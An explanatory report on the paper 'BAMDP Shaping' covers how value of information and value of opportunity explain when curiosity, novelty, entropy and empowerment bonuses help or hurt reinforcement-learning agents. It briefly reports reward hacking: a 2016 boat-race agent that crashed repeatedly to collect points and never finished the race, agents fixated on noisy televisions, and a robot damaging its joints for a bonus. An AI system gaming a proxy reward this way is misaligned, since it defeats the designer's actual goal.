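# Value of information and value of opportunity: Aly Lidayan's account of why pseudo-rewards help or hurt

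## What are pseudo-rewards, and how can learning itself be treated as a decision problem?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward that defines the task is called the true reward. Designers often add a second reward, called a pseudo-reward, to guide the learning, such as a bonus for seeing something new or getting nearer to a goal. Pseudo-rewards have helped agents in many complex environments, but they can also do the opposite of what the designer wanted. For example, a bonus for surprising observations is meant to make an agent explore, but it can keep the agent watching a television that changes channels at random instead of exploring the rest of its environment.

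*BAMDP Shaping* aims to explain both the successes and the failures of pseudo-rewards with one theory. Aly Lidayan, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell wrote the paper at the University of California, Berkeley, posted it in September 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They treat every pseudo-reward as a signal of how valuable the agent's situation is, and they count what the agent has learned as part of its situation. In their account, a pseudo-reward helps if it tracks that value closely enough and does harm otherwise. To define the value, they need a theory of how an ideal learner would behave, which they take from work that began in the 1950s.

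### States, rewards and returns

Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) give the usual set-up in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. For a robot in a maze, the state might be the square it stands on, the action a move in one of four directions, and the reward 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. If the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

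A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts for 0.95 if it comes one step later and about 0.60 if it comes ten steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and its optimal value is its value under the best policy.

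An agent that already knew its MDP could in principle work out the best policy without acting. A learning agent has to find out by acting, so it faces the exploration-exploitation trade-off. According to Amin and colleagues, an agent that visits only a small part of its environment knows too little to choose well, while one that concentrates on unfamiliar parts may lose rewards it could have had at once.

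### Why designers add rewards, and which kinds

The trade-off is hardest when true rewards are sparse. In a large maze with a reward only at the exit, an agent that moves at random may receive no reward for a very long time, and until it reaches the exit it has no reason to prefer one direction over another. A pseudo-reward gives it a signal to learn from before then. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the agent trains on the true reward plus β times the pseudo-reward. Designers typically fix β by hand, although the right balance may differ between tasks and between stages of training.

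Reward shaping is the more task-specific way of doing this. A designer who knows where the exit is can reward the robot for each step that brings it closer. Lidayan and colleagues define a shaping reward as a function F(s, a, s′) of the current state, the action and the next state, so it depends only on the current step. Intrinsic motivation covers pseudo-rewards such as curiosity and novelty bonuses, which mostly do not depend on the task. These may depend on the agent's entire history of states, actions and true rewards.

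Because of that dependence on history, a maze with a bonus added may no longer be an MDP whose states are squares. Suppose a novelty bonus is 1 the first time the robot enters a square and 0 on every later visit. The same move from the same square can then get different bonuses at different times. No function of s, a and s′ can describe such a bonus, so theorems about MDPs with shaping rewards don't automatically apply to the maze with the bonus added.

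Researchers differ on where to separate reward shaping from intrinsic motivation. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat intrinsic motivation as a complicated kind of shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts novelty and curiosity bonuses as shaping, but concedes that this follows from its broad definition and that the bonuses weren't designed as shaping rules in the narrower sense. Lidayan and colleagues have a more substantive reason for grouping the two. If the history is part of the state, then a bonus that depends on the history depends on the state, so a novelty bonus is an ordinary reward, like the one for nearing the exit.

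### Making the history part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, treats learning itself as a decision problem. It starts from a prior p(M), which is a probability distribution over the MDPs that the agent might be in before it has observed anything. For Lidayan and colleagues, the prior represents the environments that the algorithm will meet in practice, such as a family of mazes or a set of Atari games. The prior can therefore be well defined even when the agent has no explicit beliefs, which is the case for most neural-network agents.

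As the agent acts, its history h grows, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

p(M | h) ∝ p(h | M) × p(M)

The agent raises or lowers the probability of each candidate environment according to how likely what the agent saw would be in that environment. For example, a robot that walks down a corridor and finds a wall can rule out every maze in which that corridor is open.

A BAMDP redefines the state as a pair ⟨s, h⟩, the physical state together with the history. Two robots on the same square are in different BAMDP states if one has searched the left half of the maze and the other has searched nothing. Every action now changes both where the robot is and what it has observed.

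The probability of moving from one pair to another is found by averaging over the posterior. If half the posterior probability lies on mazes where a door opens and half on mazes where it doesn't, trying the door leads with equal probability to a state in which the robot has passed through or one in which it has seen the door stay shut. The agent's uncertainty about the environment is thus built into the transition probabilities. Each reward is likewise the expected true reward under the current posterior. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) point out in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the resulting process is fully known. Even though the agent does not know its MDP, anyone with the prior could, given unlimited computing power, solve the BAMDP like any other MDP.

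A policy for the BAMDP maps the physical state and the whole history to an action. Viewed from the outside, any learning algorithm is such a policy, because it chooses each action based on its experience (usually after compressing that experience and discarding much of it). The policy's value in the BAMDP is therefore the return the algorithm can expect while it learns, averaged over the prior. A Bayes-optimal algorithm maximizes this average. Rewards given up in order to learn lower the return, so exploring is worthwhile only if the expected later rewards make up for them.

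The idea predates most of reinforcement learning. Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba wanted a theory of automatic controllers that improve with experience, and in *On Adaptive Control Processes* (1959) they applied Bellman's method of dynamic programming to the problem. *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, which they revised in February 1959, describes a state with two parts: a point representing the physical system, and an "information pattern" representing what the controller knows. In one example, a controller tries to keep a number small while random kicks of size 1 move it around. The probability of a kick at each step is unknown, and the information pattern reduces to two counts, the steps with a kick and the steps without. James Martin's book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* followed in 1967, and Duff (2002) studied ways of computing solutions in *Optimal learning*.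 Lidayan and colleagues cite Duff for the observation that a learning algorithm is a policy in this kind of decision process.

### The caterpillar

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed next to a bush. The butterfly usually lays its egg on the richest plant nearby, but one time in ten the neighbouring plant is richer. The caterpillar's prior therefore contains two environments. In both, eating at the weed gives a reward of 21 per step and moving between the plants gives a reward of −5. Eating at the bush gives 150 per step in one environment, which has probability 0.1, and nothing in the other. The caterpillar has to eat at the bush once to find out which environment it is in.

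With γ = 0.95, a caterpillar that stays on the weed forever gets 21/0.05 = 420. The alternative is to cross to the bush, taste it, stay if there is food and go back if there isn't. Once the caterpillar has arrived at the bush, its expected return is

0.1 × 150/0.05 + 0.9 × (0 − 5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637

The first term covers the case where the bush is full of food. The second covers the case where it is empty, so the agent gets no reward for one step, takes the penalty for the trip back, and then eats the weed from then on. Including the outward trip and one step of discounting gives −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600, which is about 180 more than the value of staying.

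The table below splits these returns by environment to show where the advantage comes from. The expected returns in the last column are from the paper, and the other values follow from its rewards and costs.

| Plan | Bush has food (10%) | Bush is empty (90%) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the weed | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Move to the bush and stay there regardless | 2,845 | −5 | 280 |
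| Check the bush and return if it is empty | 2,845 | 351 | 600 |

The trip to the bush is worthwhile only because the caterpillar can decide whether to go back depending on what it finds. The option of going back raises the return in the likelier environment from −5 to 351. A planner that ignored this option would treat the trip as a permanent move, value it at 280, and stay on the weed. This is what Lidayan and colleagues mean when they write that the Bayes-optimal algorithm must "plan through its own learning". When the caterpillar leaves the weed, its best estimate of the trip's value already includes a decision that it will make two steps later, using knowledge it does not yet have.

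The caterpillar leaves the weed at the start but, if the bush turns out to be empty, returns to the weed and stays there forever. A rule based only on the physical state can't produce this behaviour, because the caterpillar's physical state is the same both times it is on the weed. Its history is different, so the BAMDP represents these as two states with different best actions.

### What an optimal learner may never find out

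The caterpillar should check the bush because the discount factor γ is high. If γ is low enough, immediate meals outweigh later ones, and the Bayes-optimal caterpillar stays on the weed. Lidayan and colleagues give no threshold, but the two returns are equal at a γ of about 0.815. At γ = 0.8, staying is worth 105 and checking about 100.5.

The prior has a similar threshold. At γ = 0.95, a wasted trip leaves the caterpillar about 69 worse off than staying (351 instead of 420), and a successful one leaves it 2,425 better off, so the trip is worth making only if the chance of food exceeds roughly 2.8%. Below that, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never looks. If it happens to live beside a full bush, it will spend its life on a plant that provides a seventh of what the bush would. Its behavior is still Bayes-optimal, because Bayes-optimality depends on how a decision performs across all the environments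 the caterpillar might have been in.

Bayes-optimality conflicts with a more familiar standard in theoretical papers on reinforcement learning, which typically require that an algorithm eventually find the best policy for whatever environment it is in. Lidayan and colleagues argue that an algorithm that meets this requirement may well be exploring too much, since it will keep gathering information even when it should expect to lose more reward by exploring than the information will bring. The argument is sound if the goal is to maximize the agent's return over its whole life, discounted from the start. It is weaker for a designer who trains an agent in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm, and cares only about the final policy.

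*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore first, so it typically does worse early on than an agent that already has the optimal policy for its environment. A caterpillar that knew from the start whether the bush had food would expect 0.1 × 2,845 + 0.9 × 420 ≈ 662, while one that has to go and see expects 600.

### Why real algorithms fall short

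Solving a BAMDP exactly is infeasible for almost any problem of interest because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible outcomes at each step, there are about a trillion histories of twenty steps. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) says there are only a few tractable exceptions. Guez and colleagues approximated the solution by simulating many possible futures, each in an environment drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs, but their method still needs a prior that a computer can sample from.

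Widely used algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, avoid the difficulty by acting as if their beliefs will never change. Lidayan and colleagues model them as a "certainty-equivalent" algorithm. At each step, it picks the fixed policy that looks best under its current beliefs, ignoring that it will revise the policy when it learns more. With the correct prior over weeds and bushes, it compares values of 420 for staying, 280 for moving to the bush and −100 for going back and forth forever. It chooses the weed, learns nothing, and makes the same choice at every later step.

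The model describes only how an algorithm exploits what it believes. Real implementations usually add some random actions, and a caterpillar that occasionally moved at random would eventually taste the bush. But random actions are a slow way to find something many steps away, such as the only reward in a large maze. A pseudo-reward can partly make up for what the algorithm leaves out of its estimates, if it raises the apparent value of the right things.

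## What are the value of information and the value of opportunity?

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into a part that depends on where the agent is and a part that depends on what it has learned. Let V*(s, h) be the expected return of a Bayes-optimal agent that stands at physical state s with history h. Let h₀ be the history at the very start, when the agent has only its prior. Then

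value of opportunity (VOO) = V*(s, h₀)

value of information (VOI) = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

The value of opportunity (VOO) is what the agent's position would be worth if the agent still had its initial beliefs. The value of information (VOI) is the difference the agent's experience makes to that worth. In a maze with a reward at a known square, squares nearer the reward have a higher VOO. A path along an icy cliff has a low VOO because the agent is likely to fall. An agent that has only watched a randomly flickering television has a VOI of zero because nothing it has seen can help it earn more reward.

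The VOI and the VOO add up to V*(s, h). The paper states this as a lemma, but it is true by construction, since the definitions subtract a term and the sum adds it back. Two parts defined with any other baseline would also add up to V*(s, h), so the usefulness of this split depends on what it explains. The paper uses it to explain why particular pseudo-rewards help or hurt.

The pair (s, h₀) is usually counterfactual. An agent deep inside a maze has seen the corridors it came through, but its VOO is the value of being at that spot without having seen them. This value assumes that the agent starts with only the prior and then explores as well as possible, so VOO includes the benefit of future discoveries. VOI covers only what the agent has learned so far.

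### Both values for the caterpillar

The example of the caterpillar, which hatched on a weed beside a bush that has a one-in-ten chance of having food, shows how the two values behave. Lidayan and colleagues calculate the caterpillar's returns but not its VOI. The VOI figures below are this report's calculations from the paper's rewards and costs, again with γ = 0.95.

Under the caterpillar's initial beliefs, the VOO is about 637 at the bush and about 600 at the weed. The weed's VOO is well above the 420 the caterpillar would get by eating there forever, because the best plan from the weed starts with a trip to the bush.

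| Caterpillar at the bush | V*(s, h) | VOO | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not tasted it yet | 637 | 637 | 0 |
| Knows it is empty | 394 | 637 | −243 |
| Knows it has food | 3,000 | 637 | +2,363 |

If the bush is empty, the caterpillar's best option is to go back to the weed, which is worth −5 + 0.95 × 420 = 394. If there is food, it stays and gets 150/0.05 = 3,000. The average VOI over the prior is 0.1 × 2,363 − 0.9 × 243, or about +18.

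This average is small because a caterpillar at the bush can find out what is there with one bite. Already knowing the answer saves it one wasted step, and only when the bush is empty. For a caterpillar on the weed, the same knowledge saves a wasted round trip, and the average VOI is about 62.

### Why the VOI can be negative

In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which it raises the expected utility of the best decision. Lidayan and colleagues trace the classical notion to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook section, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The best decision has an expected utility of 77 with only a forecast and 91 with certain knowledge of the weather, so the knowledge is worth 14. The value is never negative, because the person could always ignore the information. Laouar, Ho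 and Sunberg's *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* similarly uses the term for the expected gain in performance from reasoning about observations.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *BAMDP Shaping*, had already used the classical notion in reinforcement learning in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998), written with Dearden and Friedman. They ask what an agent would gain by learning the true value of an action. The agent gains only if it discovers that another action is better than the one it would have taken, and the gain is the difference between their values. Since the agent doesn't know beforehand what it will learn, they average this gain over its current beliefs and call the result the value of perfect information.

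The classical value is thus an average, calculated in advance, over everything the agent might find out, whereas the VOI in *BAMDP Shaping* is calculated for one history, after the fact. This VOI combines how good the news is with how useful it is. We can separate the two by asking how much reward the caterpillar would have received if it had stuck to its uninformed plan.

At the bush, that plan is to take one bite, then stay if there is food and leave if there isn't. If the bush is empty, the plan earns about 374, and the bad news is that this is 263 less than the 637 the caterpillar expected. A caterpillar that already knows the bush is empty can skip the bite and earn 394, so the knowledge is worth about 20. The loss of 263 and the gain of 20 add up to −243. If the bush has food, the plan already earns the full 3,000. Knowing this wouldn't change what the caterpillar does, so the whole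 gain of 2,363 over what it expected is good news.

So VOI in the example is highest for knowledge that doesn't change what the caterpillar does at the bush. The news averages out to zero over the prior, leaving only the usefulness of 0.9 × 20 = 18. A pseudo-reward that exactly matched each change in VOI would penalize the caterpillar nine out of ten times it checked the bush.

In some environments, even the average VOI is negative. Suppose a trapdoor drops an agent into one of two sealed pits, always the one without food. The agent knows this rule but not which pit has the food. Under its initial beliefs, each pit has an even chance of containing food, and its VOO reflects that chance. Once the agent has fallen, it knows its pit has no food, so the VOI is negative whichever pit it lands in. The classical guarantee does not cover this case because it compares an informed agent with an uninformed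 one in the same position, and here the agent's position depends on which environment it is in.

### Does an empty part of a maze have positive VOI?

Lidayan and colleagues give a maze as an example of positive VOI. Exploring a new section, even one with no reward in it, lets the optimal agent concentrate on the smaller area that remains. This is plausible, but it depends on the prior and on where the agent is.

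We can check this with a small maze in which two rooms, A and B, open onto a hall. Walking between the hall and a room takes one step, and searching a room takes one step and yields 100 if it has a prize. We set γ = 0.95 and compare two priors. Under the first, exactly one room has a prize, with A and B equally likely. Under the second, each room independently has a prize with probability one half. Under both priors, an agent in the hall with its initial beliefs expects a discounted return of about 88. The table gives the VOI once the agent knows that room A is empty.

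| Where the agent stands | Exactly one prize | Independent prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | +6.8 | −40.7 |
| Room A | −2.6 | −47.7 |
| Room B | +7.1 | −42.9 |

If there is exactly one prize, as the paper's example seems to assume, an agent in the hall that learns room A is empty knows the prize is in B and can go straight there. If the prizes are independent, learning that A is empty only rules out one possible prize. The agent still avoids a pointless search of A, but that saves less than the agent loses in expected reward.

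Even with exactly one prize, the VOI is slightly negative just after the agent finds room A empty. With its initial beliefs, an agent in room A would have a 50% chance of finding the prize there immediately. After the search, it knows where the prize is but is two steps away from it. The VOI becomes positive only when the agent walks back to the hall, although it learns nothing on the way.

### How wrong estimates turn into lost reward

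An algorithm that always took the action with the highest Bayes-optimal value would have no use for pseudo-rewards. Real algorithms act on estimates, and Lidayan and colleagues use a lemma to connect errors in those estimates to lost reward. The quantity they measure is Bayesian regret, the expected return of the Bayes-optimal algorithm minus that of the algorithm in use. Let Q*(s, h, a) be the value of taking action a now and behaving Bayes-optimally afterwards. Then

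regret = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V*(sₜ, hₜ) − Q*(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ) ) ]

where aₜ is the action with the highest estimated value at step t, and the expectation is over the situations the algorithm actually gets into. Each term is what the agent gives up by taking that action instead of the best one. The lemma adds these losses up, discounting the later ones. It applies a result that Sham Kakade and John Langford proved for ordinary MDPs in 2002.

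A caterpillar that stays on the weed loses 9 at every step, because eating there once and then behaving optimally is worth 21 + 0.95 × 600 = 591, while leaving at once is worth 600. With discounting, these losses add up to 9/0.05 = 180, which is the difference between the optimal 600 and the 420 the caterpillar gets.

The estimates affect regret only through the action they lead to. An estimate can be off by hundreds without adding any regret if the best action still ranks first, while a small error can add a lot if it reverses a close decision. A pseudo-reward therefore has to correct the algorithm's wrong decisions, but it doesn't have to supply the full value that the algorithm overlooks.

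### A learner that doesn't expect to learn

The certainty-equivalent algorithm, which plans as if its beliefs will never change, estimates the value of an action as

max over π of E[ R(s, a) + γ V^π(s′) ]

where the expectation is over its current beliefs about the environment, s′ is the next state, and π is an ordinary policy that it assumes it will follow from then on. The algorithm chooses one π for all the environments it considers possible, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent can follow a different plan for each observation.

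The difference shows when the caterpillar is at the untasted bush. Under its current beliefs, the best fixed policy is to go back to the weed and eat there. A certainty-equivalent caterpillar therefore values a bite of the bush at 0.1 × 150 + 0.95 × 394 ≈ 389. (Lidayan and colleagues print 369, an arithmetic slip that does not affect their argument.) This estimate assumes the caterpillar will leave after one bite, even if it finds that the bush yields 150 per step.

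In fact it would stay, so the true value of the bite is 637, even for this caterpillar.

The caterpillar values going straight back to the weed at 394, slightly more than the 389 it assigns to tasting the bush. Because of this error, if someone put it on the bush, it would leave without tasting anything and give up an expected 243. A one-time bonus of 5 for the first bite would be enough to correct its choice, though its estimate would still be more than 240 too low.

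Dearden and colleagues proposed a more systematic remedy, which is to add the value of perfect information to each action's estimated value and choose the action with the highest total. The caterpillar on the weed estimates that staying there for good is worth 420 and moving to the bush for good is worth 280. Moving is better only if the bush has food, which has a probability of 0.1 and would make the move worth 2,845. The value of perfect information about the move is therefore 0.1 × (2,845 − 420), or about 243. This raises the move's total to 523, so the caterpillar goes. At the bush, the same rule gives 561 for eating and 394 for leaving, so it takes a bite.

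Dearden and colleagues found that this rule performed best of the exploration methods they tested. But it is an approximation, and Lidayan and colleagues point out that it ignores what learning about one action might reveal about the others.

### Wrong beliefs about places

An agent can also stay on the weed because its prior is too pessimistic. A caterpillar might plan perfectly, accounting for what it will learn, but start out believing that the chance of food is 1% instead of 10%. It then values the untasted bush at about 401 instead of 637, and the trip there at about 376. So it stays put, as the certainty-equivalent caterpillar does with the correct prior.

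Lidayan and colleagues describe errors of this kind as misestimates of VOO. They matter in practice because a neural network's initial weights imply some value for every state, whether or not the designer intended it, and prior knowledge is hard to program into those weights. A pseudo-reward is an easier way to add that knowledge. If a robot can see its goal from the start, it learns nothing important by walking there, but an untrained robot undervalues the squares near the goal, and a reward for getting closer corrects that. Near the icy cliff, the agent overestimates the value of the edge because it has never fallen, so a penalty helps.

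The two causes are distinct, but they don't correspond neatly to VOI and VOO. According to the paper, the remedy for certainty-equivalent planning is pseudo-rewards that signal VOI. In the caterpillar's case, though, most of the value the algorithm overlooks belongs to the bush's VOO. The 637 includes the benefit of being able to react to what the first bite reveals, which a certainty-equivalent caterpillar misses even when its beliefs about the bush are correct.

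A pseudo-reward equal to the VOI, given once at the first bite, would average only 18. It would raise the caterpillar's estimate for moving to the bush from 280 to about 297, still far below the 420 for staying. By the exact values, the trip is worth making because the VOO rises from 600 on the weed to 637 at the bush, which is enough to make up for the journey and the missed meal. The VOI is zero in both places until the caterpillar takes a bite.

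## Why do curiosity and novelty bonuses work in some environments and fail in others?

Designers can rarely calculate VOI or VOO, so they reward something they can measure, such as how badly the agent predicted what it would see next. According to Lidayan and colleagues, this helps only if the measured quantity tracks VOI or VOO in the environments the agent will face, so the same bonus can work in one environment and fail in another.

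Lidayan sorts common pseudo-rewards by the value each one signals. An attractive signal draws the agent towards situations it undervalues, and a repulsive signal drives it away from situations it overvalues.

| | No VOO signal | Attractive VOO signal | Repulsive VOO signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No VOI signal | (none) | Getting nearer the goal; having the ball in football | Penalty for surprise |
| Attractive VOI signal | Prediction error; information gain | Completing a necessary subtask for the first time | Empowerment |

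The subtask example comes from Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. An agent that chops wood for the first time learns how to get wood, which it will need again. It also gains a piece of wood toward making the pickaxe it needs to mine a diamond.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal et al., 2017) introduced a widely used curiosity bonus. A neural network predicts features of the next state from the current state and action, and the agent receives a bonus proportional to the squared prediction error. The network keeps training on what the agent sees, so the error should shrink in familiar places and stay large in unfamiliar ones. The bonus serves as a proxy for VOI because a large error suggests that the agent still has something to learn.

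But prediction errors can have other causes. If a television shows random pictures, the agent can't predict the next one however long it watches. Watching has no VOI, yet the bonus never fades. With γ = 0.95, an average bonus of 1 per step gives an agent that watches forever a discounted total of 20, which is more than the single true reward of 10 at a maze exit.

Pathak and colleagues anticipated this problem. They gave the example of an agent that stays curious about leaves moving in a breeze, and they proposed ignoring whatever has nothing to do with the agent. A second network is trained to predict, from two successive states, which action the agent took between them. The curiosity bonus depends only on the features this network learns. Moving leaves don't help predict the action, so training doesn't encourage the network to represent them.

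The remedy fails if the agent can change the television's channel. A new picture is then evidence of the agent's action, so representing the picture helps the network identify that action, but the picture is still unpredictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action that changed its channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

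Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone, with no true reward, in 54 environments. Agents that used the features of Pathak and colleagues outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks creates patterns the agent hasn't seen, while losing returns it to the familiar starting wall, so a curious agent keeps the ball in play. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works in games because designers lay them out to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, success in games is weak evidence that prediction error tracks value in environments that nobody designed for players.

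Prediction error can also miss valuable information. In the caterpillar problem, the results of moving and staying are fully predictable, and only the reward at the bush is unknown. A network that predicts states would make no error, so the caterpillar would get no bonus for the one bite it needs to take.

### Counting visits

A simpler novelty bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state, and is commonly set to 1/√n on the n-th visit. If a television has only a few pictures, this bonus soon fades, even if the pictures appear in random order. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an agent that keeps visiting one state collects bonuses with a total discounted value of about 6.7. After a hundred visits, the remaining bonuses are worth less than 2, whereas a prediction-error bonus that stays at 1 per step is still worth 20. (These figures are this report's own.) *How to Stay Curious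 while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that agents using counts reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but that counts are impractical in environments with many unique states.

Random network distillation (RND) is a substitute for counting. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues use a neural network with fixed random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce that list, and its error is the bonus. The error should be small for observations similar to those the agent has already seen.

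Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. Only a lack of data indicates novelty. RND avoids errors from randomness and unsuitable models, because the first network always gives the same output for the same picture and designers can choose a second network capable of matching it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The best earlier methods had found about half, among those that didn't use expert demonstrations or the game's internal state.

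RND still can't distinguish useful novelty from useless novelty. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a television with an infinite number of channels, each showing something new and irrelevant. The bonus for watching it never fades. RND may also fail to reward a place that looks familiar but behaves in a new way, because it predicts features of the current observation rather than what will happen next.

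An experiment in *Beyond Surprise* (2023) suggests that ordinary noise can be enough to make RND fail. The agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time. Watching earned the highest RND bonuses, and the RND agent did no better at the task than an agent with no bonus. RND can also fail because its bonus disappears over time as the second network learns to generalize, according to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023).

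### Information gain and irrelevant facts

An information-gain bonus rewards the agent for becoming less uncertain about its environment. Once the agent knows that a television's images are random, it learns nothing more about how the environment works by watching, so it gets no bonus. Lidayan and colleagues consider information gain a good signal of the value of information when everything the agent could learn helps it earn reward.

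A bonus for gaining information measures the wrong thing in environments where much of the information doesn't help the agent. Suppose an agent has to find out which of two doors leads to the exit, and there are also ten switches, each of which either works a lamp or does nothing. If every possibility is equally likely, learning about the doors gives one bit of information and learning about the switches gives ten. The agent therefore gets ten times the bonus for learning about the switches, even though that information has a VOI of zero.

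Some bonuses even give more reward for learning less. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares two options in an environment with four unknown bits. The first reveals all four at once, and the second reveals three in sequence and never the fourth. A bonus equal to the reduction in entropy is 4 bits for the first option and 3 bits for the second, so the agent chooses to learn everything. A bonus that adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen possible worlds is 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second, so the agent chooses to learn less.

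Viteri and colleagues also describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At startup, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or turn on a display of random colours and digits. They prove that agents maximizing particular prediction-error or empowerment bonuses choose the display, as do agents maximizing a count-based bonus over at least 64 steps. They judge agents by how much evidence they gather, whether or not it helps them earn reward. So these bonuses can fail even as measures of information, regardless of its value.

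### Entropy bonuses set too high

An entropy bonus is proportional to how randomly the agent chooses its actions. It represents the value of information from trying different things, and helps an agent that has settled too early on a mediocre routine. Lidayan and colleagues warn that the bonus has to be in proportion to the true reward, giving the example of a robot that gains more from the bonus for overextending its joints than it loses through the damage.

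The right proportion depends on the size of the rewards, as the caterpillar example shows. Suppose the caterpillar already knows that the bush is empty, so it has nothing left to learn. Eating the weed forever is worth 420, while tossing a fair coin at each step to decide whether to stay or move is worth about 60. The coin provides one bit of entropy per step, or 20 bits in total after discounting. If the bonus exceeds about 18 per bit, the caterpillar does better by tossing the coin forever. If the rewards were ten times smaller, a bonus above about 1.8 per bit would have the same effect.

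### When a signal about places is wrong

Pseudo-rewards that signal VOO can also fail, because they rely on a designer's assumptions about which situations are good. A reward for nearing a visible goal works if getting nearer brings the agent closer to success. Points are a good signal in Pong because the player with more points wins. But in a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported on in 2016, the goal was to finish first, and the agent instead learned to collect points by crashing its boat over and over.

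Penalties for surprise have the opposite purpose. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a penalty for unpredictable surroundings teaches an untrained driverless car to keep away from erratic drivers before it has had an accident. This works as long as surprising things tend to be dangerous. In Times Square, the changing advertisements are surprising but harmless, so a car penalized for them would make pointless detours. Lidayan and colleagues recommend penalizing only surprises that could cause accidents, such as the movements of other vehicles. Penalties for surprise can also fail in a maze with a distant reward, where an agent that avoids surprise may sit in front of a blank wall forever.

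### Splitting empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. Lidayan and colleagues define it as the mutual information between the agent's action a and the next state s′, and split it into two terms:

I(s′; a | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′)

H(a | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. Lidayan's account treats it as an attractive signal of VOI, like an entropy bonus. H(a | s, s′) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the result is known. It is high when different actions lead to the same result, as they do when the agent is trapped or buried. This term has a minus sign, and the account treats it as a repulsive signal of VOO.

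For example, a robot that moves in one of four directions with equal probability has an empowerment of 2 − 0 = 2 bits in the middle of a room, where each move leads to a different square. In a corner, two of the four moves leave it where it is, so its empowerment is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. If lava has engulfed it, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende found in 2015 that empowerment led agents to barricade themselves in a tiny corner to escape lava, although the usual account is that it draws agents to places where they have the most influence, such as the middle of a room. Lidayan and colleagues explain the barricading by the value of opportunity (VOO) term, which treats being engulfed by lava as worse than being confined to a corner.

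The numbers support their explanation of the corner, but the labels for the terms are less well supported. The supposed VOI term is 2 bits in all three places, so it can't help the robot choose between them. The same mutual information equals H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, a), the variety of possible results minus their randomness once the action is known. In this form, lava has zero empowerment because the first term is zero. Which term reflects the danger therefore depends on how one writes the formula.

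### People and agents in an open world

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) tested which measures are associated with successful exploration. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older play a modified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes without telling them about any goal or score. They also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps, with 13 runs of each. The first received a novelty bonus based on RND, the second a bonus for visiting diverse states, and the third a true reward for staying healthy and unlocking the game's achievements, such as collecting resources and building tools.

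Lidayan, Du and colleagues calculated three quantities for each player. Entropy measured how evenly the player's time was spread over different states, information gain measured how new each combination of state and action was to the player, and empowerment measured how much the player's actions affected what happened next. Among both adults and children, entropy and empowerment correlated significantly and positively with the exploration scores based on achievements, but information gain had no consistent correlation with them. The researchers suggest this is because a player can get a high information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter have no effect.

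This fits the rule that a measure is useful only to the extent that it suits the domain. But the study did not calculate VOI, and part of the correlation may come from how it defined a state, which included what the player was carrying. Players who collected more kinds of things therefore automatically visited more states. High entropy among successful players also doesn't show that an entropy bonus makes an agent successful. The agents with a bonus for diverse states ended up with lower entropy than the other trained agents. Adults outscored both kinds of agent with intrinsic motivation on every exploration measure.

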